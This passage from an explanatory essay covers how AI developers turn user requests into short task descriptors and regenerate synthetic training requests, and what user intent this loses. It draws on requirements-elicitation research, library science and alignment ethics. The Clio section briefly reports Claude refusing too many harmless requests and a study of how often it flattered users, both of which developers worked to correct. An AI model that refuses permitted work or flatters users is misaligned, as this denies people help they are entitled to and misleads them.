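# What user intent is lost when requests are abstracted into task descriptors

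## How a request becomes a task descriptor and then a new request

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. To turn one into an assistant, companies train it further on requests, which are the words a user would send, along with any attached document and the earlier turns of the conversation. Users send millions of requests every day, but developers often cannot train on them directly or prefer not to. They can instead reduce each request to a short description of the task and have a language model write new requests from the description. This may lose part of what the user wanted, and a model trained on the new requests might then learn to perform a type of task instead of satisfying the person who asked.

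The further training takes two main forms. In fine-tuning, developers show the model requests paired with good responses and adjust its internal numbers to make such responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a person, a program (such as one that runs code against tests) or another language model with instructions on what to reward. Both forms need many requests, and a grader can reward only what it can detect in the material it receives.

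### One request in four steps

In an invented example, a tenant pastes a long draft into a chat window and writes: "Can you make this email to my landlord shorter? It's about the broken boiler. He ignored the last two I sent, and my lease is up for renewal."

The developer first collects this request along with many others. In the second step, abstraction, a language model reads the request and writes a task descriptor, a short label that replaces the request in later steps. Here the descriptor is "editing: shorten an email". Another language model, the generator, then receives the descriptor without the tenant's message and writes a regenerated request, perhaps "Cut this announcement to my team to 100 words", with a made-up announcement attached. Finally, the developer trains a model on the regenerated request, either by fine-tuning on a stronger model's response or by reinforcement learning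 against a grader.

The new request leaves out the landlord, the boiler, the two unanswered emails and the lease. It adds a team, an announcement and a 100-word limit that the tenant never set. A grader can count the words in the shortened announcement, but can't find out whether the tenant's email would have got the boiler mended, because no tenant made the new request.

Published methods differ a good deal in what they put into the descriptor, and in whether the first step involves real users at all.

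### Reasons to abstract

Privacy is the obvious motive. The tenant's draft probably contains two names and an address, which the descriptor omits. Mireshghallah, Su and colleagues (2022) point out in *Privacy-Preserving Domain Adaptation of Semantic Parsers* that developers of assistants such as Siri and Alexa are generally not allowed to look at what users say to the assistants, so they work from "limited and contrived" dialogues in which paid workers pretend to be users. Training on the real conversations with no human reading them would not solve the privacy problem, because models memorise details of their training data and attackers have extracted whole passages from them.

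A second motive is coverage. Once requests have become descriptors, a developer can count them, notice a kind of task that the system handles badly, and order more examples of it. A person also has to notice some gaps, because training can't close them. Mireshghallah and colleagues give the example of users who keep asking an assistant to hop up and down. Training on those requests won't let the assistant hop, so someone has to see the demand and build the legs.

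Developers also abstract requests to produce training data at scale. Writing requests by hand is slow and expensive, whereas a developer can generate as many requests from a single descriptor as they are willing to pay for. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) justify *CodecLM* mainly by cost, together with the wish to tailor training data to a particular use, such as one company's internal assistant. They do not give privacy as a reason, so a developer with full permission to train on raw conversations might still abstract them.

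These motives conflict because a short, general label is better for privacy, but coverage benefits from enough detail to tell similar tasks apart.

### Descriptors made of code and descriptors made of keywords

Mireshghallah and colleagues use one of the more detailed descriptors, the semantic parse. This is a small program that an older, task-oriented assistant creates from a user's sentence and then runs. For a question about today's weather in New York, the parse would be roughly a call to a weather function with the place and date filled in. The researchers trained one small model to generate parses like those behind the private requests, and a second to write an utterance for any given parse. They trained both under differential privacy, a formal limit on how much the result can reveal about any single record. The developer can then sample a new parse, turn it into a new utterance, and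 give that utterance to human annotators.

The two-stage method reproduced the range of user requests better than a single model that learned to write utterances directly. It covered 80% of the 25 function types most common in the private data, compared with 64% for the single model. A parser that learned a missing function from the two-stage utterances was also 13.4% more accurate on that function.

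Two other comparisons show that the content of the descriptor mattered. When the researchers replaced the parse with one of ten domain labels, such as "flight" or "hotel", the results were on average better than with no label but worse than with the full parse. When they shuffled the data so that each utterance was paired with the parse of a different one, overlap across all function types fell from 63.9% to 23.2%, well below the 47.5% of the single model, which had no intermediate step.

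A semantic parse, however, is an unusually complete descriptor. It holds everything the software will act on, so the software could not have used anything it leaves out. It is also nearly unique to each utterance, so the researchers treated the parses as private data too. General-purpose assistants have no equivalent, because they have no fixed list of functions in which "my lease is up for renewal" could fill a slot. The designer of a descriptor has to decide what is worth keeping.

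CodecLM, a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues at Google, keeps very little of each request. Its models are long out of date, but it includes all the prompts, so every step can be inspected. The paper calls the requests "instructions" and the descriptors "metadata". A strong language model does the abstraction, which the paper calls encoding. The prompt asks for one use case and at most three skills, each two or three words long and "transferable" to similar questions. It includes worked examples to show how coarse the answer should be. In one, the question "How to read a large file (> 2T) using python?" is reduced to the use case "code generation" and the skill "python". This omits the size of the file, which is the whole difficulty of the question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that richer descriptors are possible, but they chose use case and skills because these apply to almost any request.

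Before generating new requests, they also expand the set of descriptors to 200 by pairing the use case of one request with skills from others, and they remove unreasonable combinations by hand. Some descriptors therefore do not represent a request that anyone wrote.

In the next step, decoding, the generator receives a use case and its skills and writes several varied instructions that fit them. It receives no sample requests, so that it has none to copy. The resulting instructions tend to be simple, so a procedure called Self-Rubrics makes some of them harder. The strong model writes four criteria for judging how difficult this type of request is, with a matching list of actions that would make it harder, then picks an action at random and rewrites the request to apply it. For the use case "business plan development", the actions include adding a SWOT analysis (a table of strengths, weaknesses,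 opportunities and threats) and adding a comparison with competitors. These requirements are plausible for business plans in general, but the generator adds them to make the task harder, without drawing on any user's circumstances.

The last step before training is a filter. The strong model and the weaker target model, the one due for training, both answer the regenerated request, and the strong model scores both answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. If I is the request, f_s and f_t are the strong and the target model, and S is the score, the quality gap is

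G(I) = S(f_s(I)) − S(f_t(I)).

When the gap exceeds 3 points in either direction, the request joins the training set with the better answer. Otherwise it goes through another round of complication, up to a maximum of four rounds including the first writing. Over 70% of the final set came from the first round. One model writes the requests, answers them and marks the answers, and it never sees an original request again after encoding.

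Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned small models on the result and compared each with the strong model on four sets of test requests. ChatGPT judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. The score is the share of test requests on which the small model won or tied. The table gives the scores for LLaMA-7B after training on 2,000 examples. The baseline is Self-Instruct, an earlier method that prompts a model with existing requests to generate similar ones, without using descriptors.

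| Test set | Baseline | Best rival method | CodecLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evol-Instruct (218 requests) | 72.0% | 75.7% | 79.8% |
| Vicuna (80) | 81.3% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| Koala (180) | 67.8% | 72.8% | 74.4% |
| Self-Instruct (252) | 65.9% | 72.2% | 78.2% |

With the larger LLaMA-13B, CodecLM's lead over the best competing method shrank to between one and four points. On text-bison, a Google model that had already had instruction training, CodecLM improved scores on three test sets and lowered them by two points on the fourth.

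The percentages make the improvement look larger than the counts do. On Evol-Instruct, the trained 7B model won 29 comparisons, tied 145 and lost 44, which put it ahead of the baseline by 17 requests out of 218. When Wang and colleagues added the components one at a time on this test set, descriptors alone accounted for 7 of the 17, Self-Rubrics for 5 and the filter for 5. The improvement is small but probably real, since the differences were in the same direction on all four test sets and GPT-4 as judge gave a similar ranking. The models tested were far weaker than current ones.

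The experiment measures only which of two answers a judge preferred after reading a test request. The Koala set consists of real users' requests that had appeared online, but nobody asked those users which answer would have helped them, so an answer that fitted a request's wording but missed its purpose could win. The experiment also does not test the first step of the pipeline as the tenant would encounter it, because the original requests came from a fifth of each test set, not from a product's users. Wang and colleagues suggest user traffic as a practical source of requests but did not try it.

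They also discarded some of the descriptors and generated more requests from each remaining one, keeping the total number of requests constant. Performance stayed close to the full result when at least 60% of the descriptors remained. Some of the lost task types were evidently not needed to get a similar score from the judge. Either the remaining descriptors overlapped with the missing ones, or the test is not very sensitive to what the training requests were about.

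### Clio: summaries and clusters of real conversations

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has used a tool called Clio to abstract real users' conversations on a far larger scale. It published Clio in December 2024 as a tool for analysing how people use Claude, not for making training data. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), which announced the tool, compares it to Google Trends.

In *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), Claude reads a conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done, under instructions to leave out private information. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers close to the lists for answers with similar meanings, and a standard algorithm sorts the embeddings into clusters. Claude then writes a title and summary for each cluster, based on a sample of its conversations. Further rounds of grouping produce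 a hierarchy from a few dozen broad headings to thousands of narrow ones, with titles such as "Explain and analyze cancer immunology research and treatments". The system drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and Claude then removes any that still contain private details. The definition of "private" is broad enough to protect a village of 100 people or a business of 15. Processing 100,000 conversations costs only about $49.

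The tenant's request would be reduced twice here, first to a summary of the conversation and then to a cluster title. The summary might well include the ignored emails and the lease, since neither identifies anyone. The cluster title could include them only if many other conversations shared them, which is unlikely. So aggregation can remove harmless details that the privacy instruction would have allowed.

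To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model write 19,476 conversations from a known list of topics and checked whether Clio could recover the distribution. It put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is a strong result for a tool meant to count topics, but the model wrote each test conversation to fit a category, whereas the tenant did not start from one. Tamkin and colleagues list the inability to fully capture a user's intent among Clio's fundamental limitations, and they add that the privacy measures restrict how much detail it can extract.

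How much of the user's intent is kept also depends on the question Claude answers about the conversation. In Clio's own usage study, the question was about the task, but someone could just as well ask what the user has already tried. Anthropic, which renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, described a pilot in which outside researchers write a fixed set of questions for Claude to answer. One example is whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point.

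### From usage analysis to training data

Anthropic's staff had linked Clio to training from the start, though only in conversation. The programmer Simon Willison transcribed part of a video interview that accompanied the release in *Clio* (2024), a note on his weblog. In the interview, a team member says they look for clusters in which Claude refuses too many harmless requests, but "we're not using the actual conversations to make Claude less refusally". Instead, they hire people to write data on the clusters' topics and also generate synthetic data on them. This is the four-step pipeline in outline, with a cluster as the descriptor. A topic label may well be enough for this modest purpose. Who is asking and why hardly affects whether Claude should discuss the combat statistics of a Dungeons & Dragons monster, though it does affect whether Claude has written the right email to a landlord.

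More recent documents show parts of the same process. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report Anthropic released with that model in April 2026, describes 3,600 tasks written by a language model, 3,170 of them based on Clio's clusters of real usage. Here requests became descriptors and then new requests, but Anthropic used the tasks to test which ones the model preferred, not to train it. The card also lists synthetic data from other models as training material but doesn't explain how those models were prompted. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text and the prompts used in reinforcement learning, but these categories are too broad to show where any particular prompt came from.

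*Claude Insights Reveal 1M Chat Trends*, from the news aggregator Blockchain.News, reports that Anthropic used findings from a million conversations, including how often Claude flattered its users, to train Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. In a post from the same day, apparently about the same study, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had collected and analysed all the data with Clio. Such findings can be applied in training by revising a grader's instructions as easily as by regenerating requests, and the report does not show which happened.

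Google and Apple have each described a related technique. *Beyond billion-parameter burdens* (Wu, 2025) presents a Google Research method that assigns each private text to one of about a thousand topics and represents every text on a topic by the same ten keywords. A small generator learns to produce texts from keywords, then writes new ones in proportion to how common each topic was. Because the generator trains on the private texts, under differential privacy, some of what the keywords omit can still reach its output. The researchers tried the method on chatbot conversations, among other material, and measured how well a model trained on the synthetic text predicted the real text, but not whether anyone got better answers.

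Apple works in the opposite order. It generates synthetic emails without looking at any user's mail, and sends embeddings of them to the devices of users who have agreed to share analytics. Each device picks the ones closest to a few recent emails. Apple learns only which synthetic emails were picked most often overall, and can use those to generate training or test data, for instance by turning an invitation to play tennis into one to play soccer. Apple is describing actual products, but the data are emails for an assistant to summarise, not requests to an assistant.

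These three companies have published mostly methods, plus a few remarks about their use. None has described a product model trained on regenerated requests in enough detail for readers to check whether intent was lost. Any claim about how such training affects the assistants people use today must therefore rely on experiments with other models.

User requests can also reach training data without being abstracted. When Clio appeared, Anthropic did not by default train its models on conversations. With its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic began letting users of its consumer plans choose to allow this. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the material it may then use includes the entire conversation. If a tenant had agreed to this, their whole request could go into training, including the ignored emails and the lease.

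## The difference between a request, an intention and a need

"Intent" can mean what a user typed, what the user was trying to do, or what would have helped. Abstraction can preserve one of these and lose another, so each needs its own name.

The request is everything the user sends. The intention is what the user is trying to get done by sending it. The need is the set of conditions the response must meet to serve the user's purpose, whether or not the user stated them. People usually know their own intentions, but they may know only some of these conditions.

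The tenant's email is one case in which the three come apart. The table adds two more, also invented.

| Request | Intention | Need |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you make this email to my landlord shorter?", with the draft and remarks about the boiler, the ignored emails and the lease | Have a shorter email to send | The email gets the boiler mended and does not spoil the lease renewal |
| "It's cold in here", said to someone sitting beside a heater | Get that person to turn the heater on | The speaker ends up warm |
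| "How do I raise the time limit on my checkout page? Customers get an error after 30 seconds." | Raise the time limit | Customers can pay |

Suppose an assistant cuts the tenant's draft to two friendly lines and leaves out the unanswered emails. The tenant gets what they set out to get, but the landlord can easily ignore this message too. The tenant may also want to stay on good terms with him. Politeness would then be a tacit constraint, a condition on a good response that the user holds but does not state. The remark about the lease is a cue, a detail from which a reader can infer an unstated part of the need, but it is not conclusive. A tenant who hopes to renew probably wants a gentle email, while one who is ready to leave may want to use the renewal as a threat, and both could have made the same remark.

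In the cold room example, the speaker makes no explicit request. A listener who replies "Yes, it is" responds to the words but misses the intention, while one who shuts an open window meets the need in a way the speaker did not have in mind. The short description "wants the heater on" expresses the intention more clearly than a transcript would, but only an observer who knew where the listener was sitting could have written it. The listener's position is part of the context, meaning the facts about the user's situation that affect which response would meet the need.

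The checkout page is the difficult case because the user is wrong about what would fix it. Suppose the page is waiting for a payment service that has closed down. Even a perfect answer to the question would only make customers wait longer for the same error. A programmer would suspect this from the user's second sentence, which the user could have left out.

A descriptor such as "editing: shorten an email" preserves the tenant's intention fairly well but omits most of the need. "Web development: change a time limit" would be worse, because it would keep the user's mistake and omit the evidence that it was a mistake.

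### What librarians do with a question

Reference librarians have long dealt with people who ask for the wrong thing. Taylor (1968), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, drew on taped interviews with librarians at specialist libraries to describe four levels of question. The visceral need is a gap in what a person knows, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction they could not put into words. The conscious need is an ill-defined description in their head, which they would express as a rambling statement. The formalized need is a clear statement of what they are unsure about. The compromised need is the question they put to the library, recast to suit what they think its files can deliver.

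A good librarian works backwards from the compromised need to the formalized need and, if possible, to the conscious one. It is usually most useful to find out why the person wants the information, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain what they want it for. In Taylor's examples, one person asked for an address from a directory but turned out to need a search on moulds, and another wanted to check that a certain place existed but needed information on rat repellents.

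A task descriptor may record a compromised need, which the user has adjusted to fit what they think the assistant can do. The tenant may have asked for a shorter email because they think of chatbots as editing tools. They might have asked how to get the landlord to act if they had thought an assistant could advise them on that. In that case, "editing" describes the tenant's guess about the assistant, and a developer who uses the descriptor to generate more editing requests is training a model on that guess.

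Taylor's evidence is thin by present standards. He set out the four levels, citing earlier work, before he turned to the interviews, and he reported no counts. He chose specialist librarians partly because their clients tended to be highly motivated and to know what answer they would accept. His examples show that a question can change completely in conversation, but not how often it does.

### What an assistant ought to follow

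Taylor's librarians try to find out what a person needs and assume they should provide it. The philosopher Iason Gabriel treats that as an open question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), where he compares several things an AI system could follow.

An AI system could follow instructions to the letter, as happened when King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. It could follow expressed intentions, which requires it to understand what people mean, including the customs and institutions that allow them to leave things out. Gabriel supports work on closing this gap between instruction and intention, but doubts that closing it would be enough, because an intention can rest on bad information, as the checkout owner's does. The system could also act on revealed preferences (what a person's behaviour indicates they prefer), informed preferences (what they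 would want if they were rational and knew the facts) or interests (what is objectively good for them).

The need, as defined here, is closest to an informed preference but much narrower, because it concerns the response to a single request and takes the user's purpose as given. If a smoker asks where to buy the cheapest cigarettes nearby, a response that serves the need names the right shop, even though smoking is against the smoker's interests. Whether an assistant should ever look past the user's purpose is a moral question, which Gabriel's list is meant to raise. Abstraction causes a problem before that question arises, because an assistant that cannot tell what the purpose is can neither serve it nor object to it.

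*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes existing alignment work as relying heavily on revealed preferences, or what people's choices and clicks suggest they want. It gives the example of someone who clicks on a link without benefiting from it. Similarly, a tenant with a broken boiler might choose the friendlier of two draft emails, send it and get no reply. The choice shows which draft the tenant preferred, but the tenant still needs the boiler repaired. Gabriel adds that many different goals would make the same behaviour the best choice. A tenant might ask for a shorter email to sound firmer or to sound less angry, so anyone who infers the goal from the behaviour has to make assumptions about the person.

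### Things people did not say and things they could not say

Neither Taylor's levels nor Gabriel's list explains in much detail why part of a need stays out of the request. Researchers in requirements elicitation, the part of software engineering concerned with finding out what people need, have a vocabulary for this. In 2013 Gervasi and colleagues proposed four predicates, statements that are true or false of a given piece of information. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, apply them to a conversation between a customer and an analyst:

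- **Relevant:** the information matters to the system under discussion.
- **Accessible:** a particular person can use it in reasoning or acting.
- **Expressible:** the customer is able to put it into words.
- **Articulated:** the customer did put it into words.

Let k* be something the customer knows, and k something related that the customer said instead. Write c for the customer, a for the analyst, ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not". Leaving out an index for the passage of speech concerned, one definition of tacit knowledge is then

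tacit(k*) = relevant(k*) ∧ accessible_c(k*) ∧ ¬expressible_c(k*) ∧ articulated_c(k) ∧ ¬accessible_a(k*).

In words, the formula describes a customer who knows something that matters, cannot express it properly, and says something related that does not get the point across to the analyst. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi also use a looser definition, in which tacit knowledge is anything the customer knows but does not pass on, for whatever reason. Unlike the formula, this definition includes what the customer could have said but didn't, such as the tenant's wish to stay on good terms.

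Their study, a set of 34 simulated interviews, contains examples of both. An art historian wanted software to help match paintings to artists, but did not mention that many of the photographs he relied on existed only on paper. When the analyst asked which digital format they were in, he explained that there was no digital archive. He could have said so earlier, but had not thought it mattered. Another customer wanted an app that would show the walls of a room in a new colour, "taking light into account". He meant that the app should keep the shading that the room's lighting produces on the wall. He made this clear only with the help of the analyst's questions, which suggests that what people can express depends partly on who is helping them.

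*Unknown knowns* (2011), a one-page summary of a conference panel, lists four reasons why a customer's knowledge fails to reach an analyst. Customers may withhold it for their own advantage, not realise its value, try to share it but fail to find the words, or not know that they have it. These problems need different remedies. Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues (2018) worked with clinical experts on software to detect early signs of dementia. Their paper, *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare*, notes that exercises such as card sorting can help to surface knowledge that experts withheld or were never asked for. No such exercise is certain to reveal knowledge that experts cannot easily express, so a skilled observer may have to watch them work.

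This distinction limits how much of the loss we can attribute to abstraction. If the tenant could not put something into words, the request never stated it, so a descriptor could not leave that statement out. The descriptor could still omit signs of it, though. "Taking light into account" is a poor description of what the customer wanted, but it was a sign that he wanted more than a change of colour, and a three-word summary of his idea would probably omit it.

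Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi argue that unclear passages are useful because they prompt the analyst to ask questions. One customer wanted an app to show how long it would be until the next bus, and also where the bus was. The analyst could not see why the location was needed. The customer explained that he wanted to know whether the bus was stuck in traffic, and the hidden goal was to let people choose another means of transport if it was. "Bus arrival times" would have been a fair summary of the idea, but it would have left out the request for the bus's location, which prompted the analyst's question.

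The three accounts correspond roughly as follows.

| | Taylor | Gabriel | Gervasi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Compromised need | Instruction | What the user articulated |
| Intention | Conscious and formalized need | Expressed intention | Accessible to the user, articulated or not |
| Need | Visceral need, in part | Informed preference, for one purpose | Everything relevant, including what neither side knows |

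The bottom row fits least well, because a visceral need is still in a person's mind, but the checkout owner has no feeling, even a vague one, about a payment service that has closed down.

### Needs that form in conversation

The tenant may not have a definite need before anyone replies, though the example has so far assumed one. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intentions are typically partial plans that people fill in later. Taylor expected a visceral need to change as information arrived. If the tenant has not yet formed any view about tone, a descriptor that omits tone has not lost anything the tenant had.

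The same idea appears in research on language models. *Conversations in Space* (2026) summarises work on "intentmaking", according to which people's goals emerge through the interaction and are not complete in advance. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) presents a formal model of this process, in which a user begins with a few abstract wishes, such as a poem with an animal in it. A response about a dog leads the user to realise that they want a pet, and by the end they may want a haiku about a tabby cat. At each turn they can ask only for what they have realised they want so far, so the clarifying question "what type of pet?" does not help someone who has not yet thought of cats. The model assumes that people discover their goals this way and is not evidence that they do.

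In one of the interviews by Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, a physician wanted software that would stop general practitioners from sending patients to a dermatologist unnecessarily. The analyst asked for typical cases, and the physician mentioned patients whose doctor had prescribed an antihistamine when they needed an antibiotic, which is a wrong diagnosis rather than an unnecessary referral. When the analyst pointed out the inconsistency, the physician hesitated for ten seconds, then decided that the main goal was to help general practitioners recognise when a condition could be severe. An accurate record of his opening statement would have contained the wrong goal.

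In *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath (2022) tried to measure how much of a list of requirements comes from the customer. One of the researchers played a customer who wanted software for running summer camps. He prepared by studying about 50 user stories, which are one-sentence requirements of the form "As a camp administrator, I want to be able to add campers". The stories represented the customer's initial ideas, and the analysts never saw them.

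The researchers recruited 58 analysts, all master's students in software engineering. Each interviewed the customer for 15 minutes, worked on the material for two weeks, interviewed him for another 15 minutes and then wrote 50 to 60 user stories. The researchers randomly picked 30 analysts from those who had agreed to let their work be used, and compared their stories with the original list.

On average, 30% to 38% of an analyst's stories contained only what was already on the customer's list, 54% to 62% added something new to a subject on the list, and 12% to 20% introduced a new subject. These ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average, and individual analysts varied widely. (The abstract gives the upper figure for new subjects as 21%, but the introduction and detailed results give 20%.) The shares can add up to more than 100% because a story could count under two headings. Ferrari,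 Spoletini and Debnath conclude that analysts create requirements together with the customer rather than strictly eliciting them.

The analysts wrote down much that was not on the list. It is less clear whether they helped to form any needs, because the customer was acting. He had no summer camp, and he was free to make up an answer where the stories gave him no reasonable one. He also did not get to accept or reject what the analysts wrote. Sixteen of the 30 analysts treated the campers as users of the software, which the researchers question because many campers are too young to own a phone. The researchers also acknowledge that some analysts may have padded their lists to reach 50 stories after half an hour of conversation.

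The percentages also give the share of the analysts' stories that came from the customer, so they don't measure what share of the customer's ideas the analysts kept. An analyst with a low score could have dropped most of the customer's ideas, or kept them all and added many more.

In a second phase, each analyst looked at five or more similar apps and wrote roughly 20 more stories without another interview. Between 28% and 42% of these were on subjects the analyst had not covered before. The analysts could write many plausible requirements just from knowing what a type of product usually includes, whether or not this customer would have wanted them.

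The earlier set of interviews, in which customers brought their own ideas, suggests a smaller role for co-creation. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi judged what each of 232 passages that the analyst had found ambiguous had revealed. In interviews with software engineers, 75% of the passages revealed something the customer already knew, and 16% revealed something neither side had known. With experts from other fields, the figures were 84% and 12%. The researchers classified their own interviews and warn readers not to generalise from the numbers.

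But suppose the tenant has not settled on a tone. An assistant could offer a gentle version and a firm one, or ask whether the tenant hopes to renew, and the tenant would work out what they wanted by answering. The assistant can do this because the request mentions the lease. Given only "editing: shorten an email", it could ask little more than how short the email should be. The physician's new goal likewise came from an example he himself had given, and even in *DiscoverLLM* the dog is a response to the user's wish for an animal. A need that forms in conversation draws much of its material from the request.

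This reply is an argument supported by a few cases. None of these researchers removed details from a customer's opening statement and repeated the interview to see whether the same requirements emerged.

The objection does change what "lost" can mean. If part of the tenant's need did not exist when they wrote the request, nobody can score a descriptor by the percentage of the need it preserves. One can still compare what a reader could do with each text, such as which questions they would think to ask and which of their suggestions the tenant would recognise as right. Asking users afterwards what they had wanted also becomes less reliable, since a tenant who has just read a good draft may report a wish that the draft gave them.

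Invented details also look less obviously bad. Some of the analysts' additions might have pleased a real customer, and the 100-word limit that a generator made up might have suited the tenant. But a regenerated request has no user who can reject these details, as a customer can reject an analyst's suggestion.

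## What people leave unsaid when they state a need

People often leave out part of what they need when they make a request, even before anyone abstracts it. Researchers in requirements elicitation have studied which parts people omit and why. Their subjects were mostly customers describing software for somebody else to build, so not every finding applies to people typing requests into a chat window.

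### Topics that come up without a question

In an elicitation interview, an analyst talks to a stakeholder, anyone with an interest in the planned system, such as the customer or a future user. Stakeholders raise some subjects themselves and others only if the analyst asks. Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2014), in *What stakeholders will or will not say*, tried to identify which subjects stakeholders raise unprompted. They interviewed professionals in the field to draw up a list of 30 topics, then asked business people how likely they would be to share information on each one spontaneously. They also surveyed students on the topics, with social network websites as the product. From the results, they produced a diagram that helps an analyst decide which questions to prepare.

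Burnay and Snoeck (2017), in *Trust in Requirements Elicitation*, list the six topics at each end of the ranking.

| Stakeholders volunteer most readily | Stakeholders volunteer least readily |
|---|---|
| Why they need the new system | How much power its users have in the hierarchy |
| The company's financial and IT strategy | How the users relate to each other |
| Who will use the system | Best practices in the customer's business |
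| The company's departments and teams | Laws and standards that apply to the business |
| Where people should have access to the system | How the company will measure the system's success |
| The company's history | Specific facts about the customer |

The items in the left-hand column could open a project presentation. Most of those in the right-hand column are standing conditions that colleagues rarely have to explain to each other, such as who outranks whom and which rules they work under. The most important omission is the measures of success, because they are the closest to the need of the items listed. A customer can explain at length why the company wants a new system without saying how anyone will tell whether it works.

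The ranking is based on people's estimates of what they would say in an interview, which may differ from what they actually say. It also doesn't measure how much harm each omission causes. For example, a customer can safely leave out a relevant law if the analyst already knows it.

Two of the 34 simulated interviews by Ferrari and colleagues show how a law or standard can go unmentioned. One customer wanted a smart lift and discussed its functions and safety with the analyst, but neither mentioned that it would need a certificate. Another, a mechanical engineer at a public research institution, wanted software to help him buy components. He said that a recent regulation obliged him to approach every seller of a given part. The analyst doubted that anyone could do this, asked for details, and found that the engineer did not know what the regulation required. People may therefore leave out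 a rule because it is too familiar to mention or because they don't know it.

### Reasons for silence

*Context-Driven Elicitation of Default Requirements* (Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner, 2012) gives reasons for silence much like those in *Unknown knowns*: stakeholders may think an assumption irrelevant to the analyst, be reluctant to share it, or not know that they are making it. The paper describes such assumptions using default logic, which formalizes conclusions that people draw when they know of nothing to the contrary. For example, someone who hears that an animal is a bird concludes that it can fly, then withdraws the conclusion on learning that it is a penguin.

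Their main example is a company that distributes fragile goods and wants software to choose its transport firms. An employee who makes these choices now says that a firm should usually be on time. She has no information about the punctuality of one candidate, Planes & Co, but she knows that it owns its vehicles, and she assumes that firms with their own vehicles are usually punctual. For a transport firm x, her rule is

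ownVehicles(x) : M onTime(x) / onTime(x).

The part before the colon is what she has to know. M means that the next statement is consistent with everything else she knows, and the part after the slash is what she then believes. If she mentions only punctuality, the analyst will specify software that chooses differently from her whenever the records are incomplete. The rule may also have limits she has never thought about. Perhaps she would apply it to airlines but not to firms that run trains. She may also be inferring that a firm owns its vehicles from its balance sheet, which is another default. The analyst has to keep asking until her answer is something she knows rather than assumes.

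The tenant's wish for a polite email could work in the same way. The rule may be that when a lease is up for renewal and nothing suggests the landlord will refuse, it is best to stay friendly. The tenant may never have put this rule into words, even privately, but the message mentions the lease, which triggers the rule. The model's inventors did not consider this kind of case, and they assume that stakeholders reason by default. If that assumption is right, a descriptor that drops the lease removes the only visible part of the rule.

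According to *Influence of Context on Decision Making during Requirements Elicitation* (2012), stakeholders choose which requirements to state partly based on assumptions about the future conditions in which the system will run. The analyst can't see those assumptions, so a list of stated requirements may look complete but depend on conditions that nobody has mentioned.

People also leave out what they think the listener already knows. Researchers who study conversation call this shared knowledge common ground, and Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) used the theory of common ground to review elicitation methods in *Requirements elicitation*. Speakers rely heavily on common ground, but they can overestimate it. One of the customers in the simulated interviews wanted an app to tell people which bin to use for each piece of rubbish. The customer remarked that nobody would be fined for failing to recycle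 something that the municipality had not marked as recyclable. This puzzled the analyst, because as far as he knew nobody was fined for recycling mistakes. The customer had not explained something the neighbours would have known, which was that the bins in their town stood inside apartment buildings and the municipality did fine the residents.

When people describe a procedure they know well, habit may also make them skip steps without noticing. A hospital statistician told an analyst that patients who need a check-up find the phone number on the hospital's website. When the analyst asked how patients knew which of several hospitals to look up, the statistician replied that their family doctor tells them.

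What goes unsaid also depends on the listener. In *An Exploratory Study of Topic Importance in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, the conference paper that preceded their longer study, Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2014) note that information can stay implicit for a whole interview if the stakeholder considers it unimportant and the analyst never raises the subject. Stakeholders often lack the knowledge to judge what is important. The art historian whose photographs existed only on paper could not be expected to know how much this mattered to someone planning a database.

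There is only weak evidence for distrust, the most obvious reason for reluctance. Burnay and Snoeck asked 22 stakeholders at two Belgian organisations how much they would have to trust an engineer before sharing information on each of the twelve topics in the table. The scale ran from −3 for total mistrust to +3 for total trust. The average was −0.11, and for nine topics it was zero or lower, so most stakeholders would apparently tell any engineer most things. They wanted more trust before discussing financial and IT strategy, relations between workers and the measures of success.

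Distrust cannot explain the whole ranking, as a comparison with the table shows. Stakeholders readily volunteer the company's financial and IT strategy, although it is sensitive, but rarely mention the laws that apply, which they would share even with an engineer they hardly trusted. Distrust may well help explain why people leave out success and relations between users, since they also guard both topics. But the stakeholders rated imagined situations, and they received the questionnaire from analysts on their own projects, who may have chosen people they got on with. Burnay and Snoeck describe the work as exploratory and urge caution in applying it elsewhere.

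They also surveyed 35 analysts, who on average wanted more trust (0.42) before collecting information from a stakeholder. So some of what people do say may never reach the written requirements, because the analyst doubts the speaker.

Breaux and Singhal (2026) note in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* that a user has to ask a language model to correct the grammar of an email, but doesn't have to add that the reply should be in the same language. A descriptor can omit an assumption like this without much harm, because the generator and the grader will probably make it too. They are much less likely to share an assumption that holds for one tenant, one hospital or one town.

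### Ambiguity as a sign that something is missing

A puzzling remark gives an analyst a reason to ask questions, as with the bus app. Ferrari and colleagues ran simulated interviews between one analyst and 18 customers, of whom 7 were software engineers and 11 were experts in other fields, from agronomy to literature. The researchers sorted ambiguity into four kinds by what happens in the listener's mind.

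In the first, unclarity, the analyst can't give the words a meaning or finds that their meaning conflicts with something he already believes, as with the recycling fines. In multiple understanding, he sees several acceptable meanings and doesn't know which to choose. For example, one customer wanted to show members of parliament what was happening in "specific areas", which could have meant regions or subjects but turned out to mean regions.

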